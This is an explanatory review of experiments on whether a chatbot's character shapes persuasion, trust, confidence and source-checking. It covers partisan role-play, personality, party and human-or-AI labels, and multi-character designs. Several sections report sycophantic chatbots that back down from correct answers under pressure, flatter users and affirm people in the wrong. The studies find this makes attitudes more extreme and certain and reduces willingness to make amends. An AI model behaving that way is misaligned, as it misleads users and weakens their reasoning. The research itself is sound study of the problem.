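In the invented experiment with Ray, his arguments moved people four points and his character moved them one. The character's effect is hard to isolate in a real experiment, because giving a model a character also changes what it writes. Several teams have come close by changing a chatbot's party, its manner or what people believe about it, independently of the side it argues for. The character usually added little to the change in opinion. It had clearer effects on how people felt about the two parties and on how much they argued back.

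### Partisan role-play without a party label

The largest test, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), used short written messages rather than conversations. The researchers recruited 4,955 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Everyone outside the control group read three messages, one each on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote most of the messages, at around 187 words each. It was told to write some with the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat and others with those of a partisan Republican, and was given no role for the rest. The researchers chose each message's stance separately from its role, so GPT-4 also had to argue as a Democrat that elections are rigged and as a Republican that they are not.

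They expected a message to work better in the voice of the reader's own party, partly because people like those who resemble them and partly because earlier studies had found that people respond to arguments built on their own side's values. The table shows how much more persuasive the own-party messages were, in points out of 100:

| Own-party role compared with | Messages for a statement | Messages against it |
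|---|---|---|
| Other-party role | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| No role | +1.2 | −1.3 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Estimating roughly from the p-values, each figure has a margin of error of about two points either way. A one-point effect like Ray's could therefore have gone undetected, but an average advantage of more than four points is unlikely.

The results looked different on two issues. A message claiming that elections are rigged was 4.3 points more persuasive in the voice of the reader's own party than in the other party's voice, and a message against vaccine mandates was 3.7 points more persuasive. Both differences survived a correction for making several comparisons at once, but they are weak evidence that the role helped. Compared with messages with no role, the own-party message about rigged elections was 2.6 points more persuasive, a difference that did not survive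 the correction, and the own-party message against mandates was 0.3 points less persuasive. The gap on mandates arose because messages in the other party's voice were about four points less persuasive than messages with no role. Giving Ray the other party's politics might therefore reduce his persuasiveness more than giving him his audience's politics would increase it.

The researchers told GPT-4 not to reveal its party or refer openly to liberals or conservatives, which made it harder for the role to have an effect. Participants identified the intended party only 46% of the time, and a Republican who did not realise that the message came from a fellow Republican had no reason to trust it more. The experiment in effect varied the arguments and wording, so it is better evidence about tailoring a case to a party's values than about identity labels. Ray, by contrast, tells people that he is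 a Republican. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research found open party cues persuasive, so characters with a visible party might have done better.

GPT-4 may also have played partisans unconvincingly. The researchers suggest that its training had reduced each party to its most common opinion, so its Democrats and Republicans sounded like stereotypes. They collected their data in late 2023, and a current model could probably play a partisan more convincingly. Participants also could not reply, so the experiment did not test how a character handles objections.

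Without an assigned role, GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages than eight professional political consultants, by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points when arguing against it. The comparison is a little unfair to the consultants, who were all Democrats. Their left-leaning messages did about as well as GPT-4's, but their right-leaning messages, which they presumably did not believe, did worse.

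### Extroverts and introverts

Eder and colleagues tested manner by having participants talk with an extroverted or introverted version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or the use of animals in research. On a standard personality questionnaire, the extroverted assistant scored 5.00 out of 5 for extroversion and the introverted one scored 1.13. Participants found the extrovert warmer and exchanged more messages with it, but it did not shift their opinions more than the introvert did. On a five-point scale, opinions moved towards the assistant's side by an average of 0.198 points with the extrovert and 0.200 with the introvert.

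The assistant's stance made a much bigger difference than its manner. Assistants that supported a proposal moved people 0.183 points towards it, and assistants that criticised it moved people 0.215 points away. The two stances therefore left people about 0.4 points apart, compared with 0.002 points for the two manners.

Matching the assistant's manner to the user's personality did not make it more persuasive or more popular. Introverts liked the introverted assistant less than extroverts did, the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a conversation going with such a hesitant partner.

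Manner could still have an effect even though the two averages are nearly identical. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of half a point, for example, the 95% interval for the difference between the manners would extend about 0.06 points either way, or nearly a third of the whole shift. The prompts also changed more than manner, because the researchers had the extrovert speak more abstractly and the introvert more concretely to make the characters convincing. The extrovert's livelier delivery might have helped it while its vaguer arguments held it back, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

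### Why disagreeing chatbots seem to move people more

Eder and colleagues' participants rated an assistant as more persuasive when it shared their view, but their views moved further towards an assistant that did not. Two features of the measurement would make disagreement appear to change people's views even if it had no effect, so the results do not necessarily mean that people cannot tell what changes their minds.

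Some people already scored 5, the maximum, so an assistant that praised space exploration could not raise their scores, although a critical one could lower them.

Regression to the mean works in the same direction. An unusually high or low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because part of any extreme score is luck. Suppose a woman's settled view of space exploration is 4.0, but she misreads a question and scores 4.5 before the chat. Ten minutes later she reads it properly and scores 4.0. Although the chat didn't cause the change, the researchers record half a point of persuasion if she talked with the critical assistant, or half a point of movement away from the assistant if she talked with the supportive one.

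Random assignment protects the overall averages from this problem. People with misleadingly high scores are as likely to be assigned the supportive assistant as the critical one, so the errors cancel out. The problem remains when researchers compare people who initially agreed with the assistant with people who initially disagreed, because the faulty first score determines who counts as agreeing. A control group that gave both ratings without a chat would show how much ratings shift by chance alone, but this experiment had none.

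Assistants that disagree with a person may still be more persuasive. People who share an assistant's view have probably heard its arguments before, while opponents are more likely to hear something new. That explanation would fit the view that the arguments themselves persuade people. The finding about people's impressions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on subtracting one rating from another.

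### Personality and donations

Genç and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's personality affects a decision rather than an opinion. Each participant spent three minutes with Alex, a GPT-4o fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity, and then decided how much of €10 in virtual money to give. The differences in donations between Alex's eight personalities were small enough to be chance (p = 0.07). Of the three traits, only pessimism came close to a detectable effect (p = 0.05), and that effect was small.

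The researchers nevertheless see an indirect effect through trust and perceived competence. People rated pessimistic versions of Alex 0.22 points lower for trust and 0.37 points lower for competence. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. If these links formed a causal chain, pessimism should have cost the charity

0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55

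per person, but it did not.

Genç and colleagues suggest that gloomy language puts people in a bad mood, which makes them easier to pressure. Their data fit this poorly, because people who felt better after the chat gave more. A simpler explanation is that trust did not cause much of the giving. The researchers randomly assigned Alex's personality but not people's trust in Alex, and generous people may rate a fundraiser more kindly. The same objection applies to any study that measures how a character affects trust, finds that trust correlates with some decision, and infers that the character affected the decision.

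The study is also weak evidence that personality makes no difference. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% could tell whether Alex was an optimist or a pessimist, but only 59% could tell whether he was authoritative or submissive. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised him as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. An authoritative manner is unlikely to affect people who do not notice it. The prompts also changed what Alex said. The optimist told success stories while the pessimist dwelt on loss and death, so even a clear difference in donations might have come from the content rather than his manner.

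### What a party label adds

Kim and colleagues gave their chatbot a party label that participants could see, unlike the hidden label in the role-play experiment. Each participant picked an issue that mattered to them and described their position, which GPT-4.1 summarised. The chatbot then spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant for up to four exchanges. For example, a Democrat who opposed American tariff policy might talk to a Republican chatbot that also opposed it.

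Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards each party and guessed how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with the summary of their position. The gap between the two guesses is called perceived issue polarization. It began at 49.5 points out of 100, so people thought the parties were far apart. The table shows how the two kinds of polarization compared with those of people whose chatbot was from their own party and agreed with them:

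| Chatbot's party | Measure | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Affective polarization | Baseline | −3.12 |
| | Perceived issue polarization | Baseline | −4.62 |
| The other party | Affective polarization | −5.29 | −3.02 |
| | Perceived issue polarization | −9.64 | About −0.9 |

(The −0.9 is a calculation from a combined comparison that the researchers report.)

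Comparing the two parties within each column isolates the label's effect. The other party's label lowered affective polarization when the chatbot agreed with participants, but made almost no difference when it disagreed (−3.12 and −3.02). For perceived issue polarization, the other party's label made the perceived gap 9.64 points smaller when the chatbot agreed, but about 3.7 points larger when it disagreed. The label's effect therefore depends on what the chatbot says.

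Kim and colleagues explain this by people's expectations that members of their own party will agree with them and members of the other party will disagree. A Democrat learns nothing new about Republicans when one disagrees with her, but she does learn something about a party when a Republican agrees with her or a fellow Democrat disagrees. Agreeing opponents made people warmer towards the other party by 4.27 points, and disagreeing allies made them cooler towards their own by 2.28 points. Both changes count as a fall in affective polarization, but only the increased warmth towards the other party is obviously an improvement.

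Everyone in the experiment talked with a chatbot, so there was no group without a conversation for comparison. The 5.29-point difference could therefore mean that an agreeable opponent reduced hostility, that an agreeable ally increased it, or both.

After talking with a chatbot that played a member of the other party and agreed with them, people placed that party 11.3 points closer to their own position than the baseline group did. But the researchers had told this chatbot to agree with anyone, so its agreement was no evidence of what real members of that party think. People tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents are, so their new guesses may have been more accurate, but only by luck. A character like this could just as easily mislead people about a party that really does oppose them.

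Participants' own positions did not differ detectably between the groups afterwards, which is surprising because the assistant's stance clearly moved opinions in Eder and colleagues' experiment. The choice of issue probably explains much of the difference. Eder and colleagues assigned people topics on which opinions were not entrenched, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants chose an issue they cared about and defended a position they had written themselves. A character may therefore change how someone feels about a party on issues where it is unlikely to change their mind.

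About 73% of participants correctly identified the chatbot's stance. Among them, the effects of the two surprising combinations were larger, while the effect of a disagreeing opponent on affective polarization disappeared. Looking only at these participants weakens the protection of random assignment, because people who notice a chatbot's stance may differ from those who miss it. Democrats responded to both kinds of surprise, but Republicans responded detectably only to an opponent who agreed. The researchers had not planned this comparison between parties, and it would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

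At least four weeks later, 82% of participants answered the questions again, and nearly all the differences had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked with the disagreeing ally still saw themselves as further from their own party on the issue, by 3.89 points, compared with 5.36 points right after the chat. Kim and colleagues compare a two-point fall in affective polarization to reversing about three years of rising hostility between American parties, but that comparison is generous, since the effect did not last until the follow-up.

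### Believing that the partner is a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that varied the most basic identity label a chatbot can have, "human" or "AI". Participants discussed everyday matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model instructed to argue for the opposite view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was another participant and others that it was an AI chatbot. People who believed they were talking with an AI argued less and changed their opinions more.

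Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in its code. Arguing back strengthens people's original opinion because they have to come up with reasons for it, so those who don't bother to argue lack this defence against persuasion.

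Three further experiments support the explanation. Tomaino reports that the AI label lost some or all of its advantage when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, asked them to try to persuade their partner, or replaced the conversation with a message they could not answer. The last result is the most informative, because if people simply thought an AI was better informed or more neutral than a stranger, they should have trusted its message more whether or not they could reply.

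Tomaino's account gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear whether the label changed the results by one point or ten. Also, few people feel strongly about when to exercise, whereas on abortion or immigration they might argue with anything that contradicted them. The arguments may also have differed a little between the two groups, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. If participants who thought they were talking to an AI raised fewer objections, the model could devote more of its replies to its own case.

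Other evidence on this label is mixed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people in which a model used facts to argue against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that the participant held. The researchers introduced the model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and varied whether it had a human-like conversational tone. Beliefs weakened in every version, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

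The two sets of results may be compatible, because Tomaino's imaginary human was an ordinary participant, while this one was an expert. People may be as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine. Conspiracy theories also differ from contested questions, because facts can show that a theory is wrong but cannot alone decide whether deportations are fair. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, likewise reports little sign that persuasion depended on people knowing the source was an AI. It adds that if persuasion did depend on AI seeming objective, the effect could fade as public attitudes to AI change.

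In an earlier debate experiment with GPT-4, people who believed their opponent was an AI were more likely to come to agree with it, according to FBK Magazine. But the researchers could not tell whether the belief came before the agreement. Some people may have agreed first and then decided that such a convincing opponent must be an AI. Tomaino avoided this problem by telling people what they were talking with.

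An on-screen AI label barely affected persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, probably because people using a chatbot already assume it is an AI. Tomaino's comparison group, by contrast, believed they had a human partner. A user who picks Ray from a menu knows he is software but may still respond to him partly as if he were a bus driver, and nobody seems to have tested whether this makes him more or less persuasive. If Tomaino is right about arguing, a lifelike character could be less persuasive than the default assistant because users would enjoy arguing with him. They might also learn more, since they would have to work out why they disagreed.

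### What each view can claim

The evidence favors the view that changes of opinion come mainly from the arguments, not the character. It would be stronger if the experiments had used more distracted participants, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that a character matters most to people who are not thinking hard. These experiments paid people to read messages or hold conversations, and some excluded anyone who failed an attention check. A better test would include people who are only half-listening, such as someone talking to Ray in the car.

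None of the experiments gave different characters exactly the same arguments in a conversation. Hovland and Weiss kept the arguments identical in 1951 by putting different names on one article, but that method doesn't work in a conversation, where replies depend on what the user says. A researcher could have one model write each reply and a second model rewrite it in Ray's voice, then check that no claims were added or removed. Ibrahim and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote replies in a warmer style to train their models. With enough participants, this method could show whether Ray's character really is worth a point.

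People who think characters shape thinking can fairly say that opinion is too narrow a measure. A party label changed how participants felt about millions of real people, at least for a while, and a human label made them argue more. Characters do appear to affect users, but similarity and credibility, the reasons this view gives, do not explain much of what these researchers found. Similarity should have made people respond best to a chatbot from their own party, but the largest effect came from a chatbot of the other party. The AI label seems to have worked because people thought arguing was pointless, not because they found an AI more credible than a person.

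The most useful evidence for people who worry about a single voice is about what users like. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.28 points lower when a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with them and 0.80 points lower when one from their own party disagreed. Eder and colleagues' participants also preferred assistants that shared their opinions. People who choose their own character will therefore tend to pick one that gives them few new ideas, and a company that wants to keep its users has no obvious reason to stop them.

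Showing several characters at once would get round this preference, but the choice of characters matters. The obvious panel on the downtown charge, a Republican who opposes it and a Democrat who supports it, would confirm what most users already believe about the two parties. Kim and colleagues' results suggest giving the user a Republican who supports the charge or a Democrat who opposes it, so that she cannot predict the argument from the party label. She would probably enjoy this less. Each of their participants met only one chatbot, though, so the results do not show whether the surprise would work as well with several characters on the screen.

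## Whether a character changes trust, confidence and checking

A character that adds little to a chatbot's arguments could still change how people reason. Two people may both leave a conversation with Ray opposing the downtown charge, yet differ in how sure they are, how much they trust him, and whether they looked up his claims about traffic. Most research on these outcomes compares characters that agree with the user to those that don't. People place more trust in characters that agree with them and often come away more confident. Few people check any claims, so there is much less evidence about checking.

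### An accurate character that people liked less

Naveed and Fain tested four characters on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the objective character to judge claims on their merits, admit uncertainty, and change its position only when the user gave it a real reason. The soft-sycophantic character had to start by agreeing and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic character had to back down whenever users pushed back and could never tell them they were wrong. The fourth was the default assistant.

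Before recruiting anyone, the researchers ran the characters through published tests:

| Character | Correct after pressure | General knowledge | Accepted the user's assumptions | Told both sides they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

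For the "after pressure" column, the model answered questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The four characters scored almost the same on the general knowledge test, which involved no such pressure. The sycophantic prompts therefore left the model's knowledge intact but made it abandon correct answers under pressure. For the last column, the model responded to 1,591 personal disputes twice, once from each side. In nearly two thirds of these disputes, the hard-sycophantic character told both people that they were not in the wrong.

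Two hundred Americans then discussed content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics with one of the four characters. On five-point scales, they rated the objective character 0.78 points lower than the default assistant for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust, and all three intervals excluded zero. The objective character's average trust rating was still above the midpoint, at 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic character scored detectably higher than the default, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable.

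Naveed and Fain call this an "accuracy-approval gap". The name could mislead, because they measured accuracy in a quiz and approval in discussions of policies that have no correct answer. The instructions that made the model more reliable also made it less popular, but this does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because participants never saw the objective character hold firm on a fact while the others gave way. A company that adjusts its chatbot according to users' ratings would probably move away from the objective character and unintentionally make its product less accurate.

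In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the characters. Users of the objective character added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for users of the soft-sycophantic one. Another model then graded the final emails without being told which character had given the feedback, and the grades showed no detectable difference in quality. On a scale from 0 to 5, the difference between the objective character and the default was 0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18, so any improvement was small.

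### How often confidence fell

In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions about equally often with every character, but changes in their confidence varied more. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective character and in 3.6% of those with the default assistant. After adjusting for the topic and for participants' initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with the topic, Naveed and Fain estimated that the odds of a fall were 5.10 times as high with the objective character. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.92 to 13.56.

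The interval is so wide because very few people lost confidence after talking with the default assistant. The published percentages match 22 falls in 158 discussions with the objective character and 5 in 138 with the default. The raw odds ratio is

(22/136) ÷ (5/133) ≈ 4.3

The estimate is imprecise, because the ratio would have been 3.0 if two more of the default's discussions had ended in a fall and 7.3 if two fewer had.

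There is also some doubt about whether the characters differed at all in their effect on confidence. The comparison between the objective character and the default had a p-value of 0.0065, even after a correction for comparing every possible pair of characters. But the researchers also tested many other outcomes, including trust, satisfaction and the number of messages, which made it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. They therefore ran an overall test of the four characters for each outcome and corrected the results for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among significant results. The corrected p-value for falls in confidence was 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. That limit is arbitrary, so the result is worth following up in a larger experiment, but it isn't firmly established.

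The other two characters make the result harder to interpret. Confidence fell in 9.7% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic character and 7.0% with the soft-sycophantic one, but if agreement protects confidence, it should have fallen least often with the hard-sycophantic character. Some of the gap between the objective character and the default may therefore exist because the default's figure was unusually low. Average confidence also rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale across the whole experiment, with no detectable difference between characters. Talking about a topic seems to have made people a little surer whichever character they met, though the objective character may have made a minority less sure.

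Users of the objective character also shifted towards disagreeing with the statements, but not necessarily away from their own views, since the same shift would be recorded whether an opponent became more opposed or a supporter became less supportive. All three statements proposed a new policy, so a character instructed to look for flaws would have found plenty to say against them, whoever it was talking to.

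How far people ended up from neutral is a little more informative. By subtraction, people changed their rating without ending up further from neutral in 17.1% of discussions with the objective character and 9.4% of those with the default. They either moved closer to neutral or crossed to an equally strong opinion on the other side. But these percentages represent only about 27 and 13 discussions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

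### Characters that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer effects on confidence, based on three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants talked with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one without special instructions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The topics were gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

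Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them when they could. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. People therefore seem least likely to notice a slant when it matches their own views.

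Rathje and colleagues found that validation made people enjoy the conversation, whereas a one-sided selection of facts made them more extreme and more certain. If that is right, removing the compliments from a sycophantic character would make it less pleasant but would do little about overconfidence. It would also mean that Ray can make a user who already opposes the downtown charge more extreme and more certain without flattering her, because he keeps giving her facts that support her view.

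Naveed and Fain found no such hardening. People ended up further from neutral in 28.0% and 26.4% of discussions with the two sycophantic characters, about the same as the 28.3% with the default assistant. The study had far fewer participants, and content moderation is a less partisan subject than abortion. The default assistant was also fairly sycophantic, so making it more agreeable may have changed little.

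Agreement has an even larger effect when people ask about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

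After the live chats, people who had used the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had used the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, with gaps of 2.07 and 1.55 points in how right people felt. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

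The experiments with imagined disputes also tested agreement separately from the rest of the character. One varied whether the replies were written in a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The other presented identical replies as the work of a person or of an AI. Neither the style nor the label detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People who thought a human had written the reply did trust it more, rating its author's integrity about a point higher and its quality 0.64 points higher. But the affirmation swayed them no more than it swayed people who thought an AI had written it.

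The experiments had no neutral group because the researchers found that people tended to read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The experiments compared affirming replies only with critical ones, so the one-point gap could mean that affirmation made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them more contrite, or both. In the live chats, the chatbot had only one side's account of each conflict, and someone who came away surer of being right may have been right. The forum's verdicts make error easier to identify in the imagined disputes, but contested political questions have no such verdicts.

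### Whether lower confidence is a gain or a loss

On factual questions, researchers can compare confidence with accuracy. If a person says she is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about 70 of them should be correct. Researchers cannot score contested questions this way as a whole, although they can score the factual parts that some contain. They can still ask whether a conversation gave someone a good reason to become more or less sure.

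Suppose a woman is 60% sure that the downtown charge would reduce traffic. She asks an adviser who agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. The adviser agrees, and her confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

A sycophantic character might agree 95% of the time whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that she is right. Her confidence should stay at 60%. If she gives its agreement the same weight as the first adviser's, her confidence will rise to 75% without justification. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an example. If someone asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it is just them, the chatbot will probably say they are onto something. It will probably say the same to someone who asks whether films are getting shorter.

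The same reasoning applies to a character that always disagrees. Its disagreement is as predictable as a sycophant's praise, so only its arguments can give the user a reason to doubt herself. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants prepared with a chatbot before discussing a topic online with another person. The chatbot always opposed the participant's view, always reinforced it, or presented both sides.

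Participants who had prepared with the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, although they trusted it less. Eder and colleagues' experiment found a similar pattern. Song and colleagues interpret the larger shifts as greater openness to revising an opinion. The shifts could also be ordinary persuasion, since these participants had just heard the opposing case at length. The balanced chatbot presented that case too, but alongside arguments for the participant's own side. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

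Using the reinforcing chatbot led participants to express more agreement with their human partner in a later conversation. This might make a discussion friendlier, or it might mean that people don't challenge weak points. Either way, participants seem to have carried over a habit from using the chatbot, which measuring only their opinions would not have detected.

Naveed and Fain's objective character was more selective. On the test where the default sided with the user 71.7% of the time, the objective character did so 54.8% of the time, which is close to no lean. Its disagreement was less likely to come from an instruction to oppose the user, so a fall in confidence after talking with it is more likely to be justified than one after talking with a chatbot that would have opposed any view. But it was also blunt, and a user who lost confidence only because of its tone would have learned nothing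 about the four-day week.

Losing confidence also has drawbacks. A person with a well-founded opinion may back down simply because a machine produces objections faster than she can answer them. People who feel unsure may also be less inclined to vote or speak at a public meeting, which would leave those decisions to people who never had the conversation. Someone who becomes less sure because she has met a serious objection is better off, even if she ends up keeping her opinion.

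A confidence rating cannot distinguish these cases, but a fairly simple addition to the usual experiment might. Researchers could ask participants to write the best argument against their own view before and after the chat, then have people who don't know which character was involved grade the answers. If participants who lost confidence also wrote better objections afterwards, that would suggest their reasoning had improved. Naveed and Fain asked participants to explain briefly why their opinion had or had not changed, and such answers would be a useful start.

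### Manner and credibility

Whether people take an objection seriously depends partly on how credible they find its source. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, tested how a chatbot's manner affects this. They had GPT-4 answer three questions, about landmarks in Iceland, a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and the plot of a film. It then rewrote each answer in the voice of someone high or low in one of five personality traits, with instructions to keep the facts. The 190 participants each read screenshots for one trait and rated the credibility of the information out of 7:

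| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extroversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |

All the differences except the one for openness were statistically significant. The researchers had expected extroversion to help. They suggest that an energetic manner can make a person likeable but may make people question a chatbot's reliability.

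The largest gap reflects the content of the answers as well as their manner. The highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the careless ones, and included exact measurements, timings and reminders to book tours. The careless recipe gave the amount of garlic as "a few cloves". People who found the conscientious recipe more credible were responding sensibly to better instructions. The disagreeable chatbot was sour about the film, so part of the second gap may come from people disliking rudeness rather than favoring kindness.

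The result for neuroticism is harder to apply when designing an honest character. The neurotic chatbot worried about each step of the spaghetti recipe and kept adding "okay?" and "right?". Byeon and colleagues advise designers to avoid language that suggests uncertainty. That would often be bad advice on contested questions, because the evidence is uncertain and a chatbot should make that clear. A chatbot that calmly says the traffic studies disagree may lose less credibility than the neurotic one did, but this experiment did not test calm uncertainty.

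Warmth is also a poor guide to reliability. Agreeable answers seemed more credible here, but in Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's experiments, training models to be warm made them less accurate. Warmth may not make a chatbot more persuasive either. *Personalized to Persuade* describes an experiment with 407 people in the UK that came closer than most to holding the arguments constant. Participants read about flooding in an invented city, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. They decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. A GPT-5.4 assistant then argued against the experts, using the same pre-written points in every version.

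The assistant was either neutral or warm, and the warm version praised the user's questions and used plenty of emojis. The assistant's explanations were either plain or related to the user's work, studies or hobbies. The neutral, plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references weakened the effect by about seven points. With both, the assistant was roughly as persuasive as the neutral, plain version, perhaps because personal references fit a warm speaker better than a cold one.

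These differences need to be replicated. The experiment could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than the ones it found, and significant results from such studies tend to overestimate the effect. The personal references also made the answers about 21 words longer, which could have diluted the arguments.

Neither warmth nor the personal references detectably changed trust in the assistant or the final decision. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. The researchers conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert, but the assistant had the advantage of speaking last, and participants could question it but not the experts. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant. Trust ratings may be a poor guide to behaviour, since people who considered themselves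 knowledgeable about AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow it.

### Whether people check sources

When a character is credible but wrong, checking is the outcome that matters most. It is also the hardest to study, because most people don't check. Few people in Xue and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for references. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave people sources without their having to ask, and measured whether a character could persuade them to look at them.

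The 57 participants clicked through a pre-written conversation about coffee and heart health. Half saw a "scientific" character that used statistics and technical terms, and half saw a "friendly" one that used jokes and emojis. Both made the same claims. One of the three replies contained a factual error, and every reply had two links to pages with correct information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Even so, 38 of the 57 opened no links.

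The researchers expected the scientific character to discourage checking because it would sound more certain. They report that people loaded the source pages more often with the friendly character, but that character alone did not predict how many different links people opened. Character also had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how often they agreed with it, or how often they answered correctly.

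Even the finding about page loads is doubtful. Four people loaded sources more than 20 times each, accounting for at least two fifths of all loads. The researchers used a statistical model that assumes the variance of such counts is about equal to their average. Here the variance was about 58 and the average 3.6, so the result is probably much less certain than the model makes it look. Degachi and colleagues also found that people with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific character, while those with high health literacy opened fewer. This finding is also doubtful, because it comes from dividing 57 people, most of whom clicked on nothing, into six groups.

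The participants' comments may be more informative than the click counts. Some used chatbots to avoid visiting other pages. Others trusted the chatbot more because it supplied links, though they had not opened them. If Ray put a link after each of his traffic figures, he might gain credibility from sources that most users would never read. A useful experiment on checking would need several hundred participants and a question they cared about. It should also include some links that do not support the claims, to test whether participants notice.

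## Whether several characters help people weigh opposing views

Ghosh and colleagues argue for showing several characters at once and predict that users will compare views that a single voice would leave out. The experiments so far are small, and the one with the most careful measurements found no clear advantage over a search page listing both sides.

### How the designs work

In some designs the characters debate each other while the user watches. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, describe a system for residents whose county may get a data centre. An Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive receive the same documents and figures. One comments, the other replies, and the system then lists their shared evidence, their interpretations and any missing information in a table.

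Other designs let the user consult characters in turn. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for reading bills about AI. It has a general mode and can answer as a Civilian, a Policymaker, an AI Developer, a Philosopher or an "Alignment Agent", which considers what public services the bill could support. The user sees one viewpoint at a time and decides whether to switch.

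CivicChats is one assistant with three modes and no named characters. The user's choice of mode changes the assistant's manner and, in one case, its stance.

Some designs with several characters give the user only a result. Clay Shentrup, a software engineer in Portland, simulated the citizens' juries that assess ballot measures in some places, and Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reported that the results were in the local voters' guide. A voter can read the results but can't question the simulated jurors, so the simulation weighs the opposing views for her.

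### CivicChats and its unfinished study

Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built CivicChats to help Americans think about ballot measures, which let voters decide policies directly. According to the team's introduction, *CivicChats*, users pick a measure and chat about it. They can record their position as yes, no or undecided and change it as they go. The assistant draws on Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections, and can search the web.

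Suppose the downtown charge were on the ballot and a user leaned towards yes. In question-and-answer mode, the chatbot would explain what the measure does and give the main considerations without favouring a side. In argumentative mode, it would make the case against the charge, much as Ray does but without the bus driver's life story. If she leaned towards no, it would argue for the charge instead. In reflective mode, it would ask what values her view rests on and what would change her mind.

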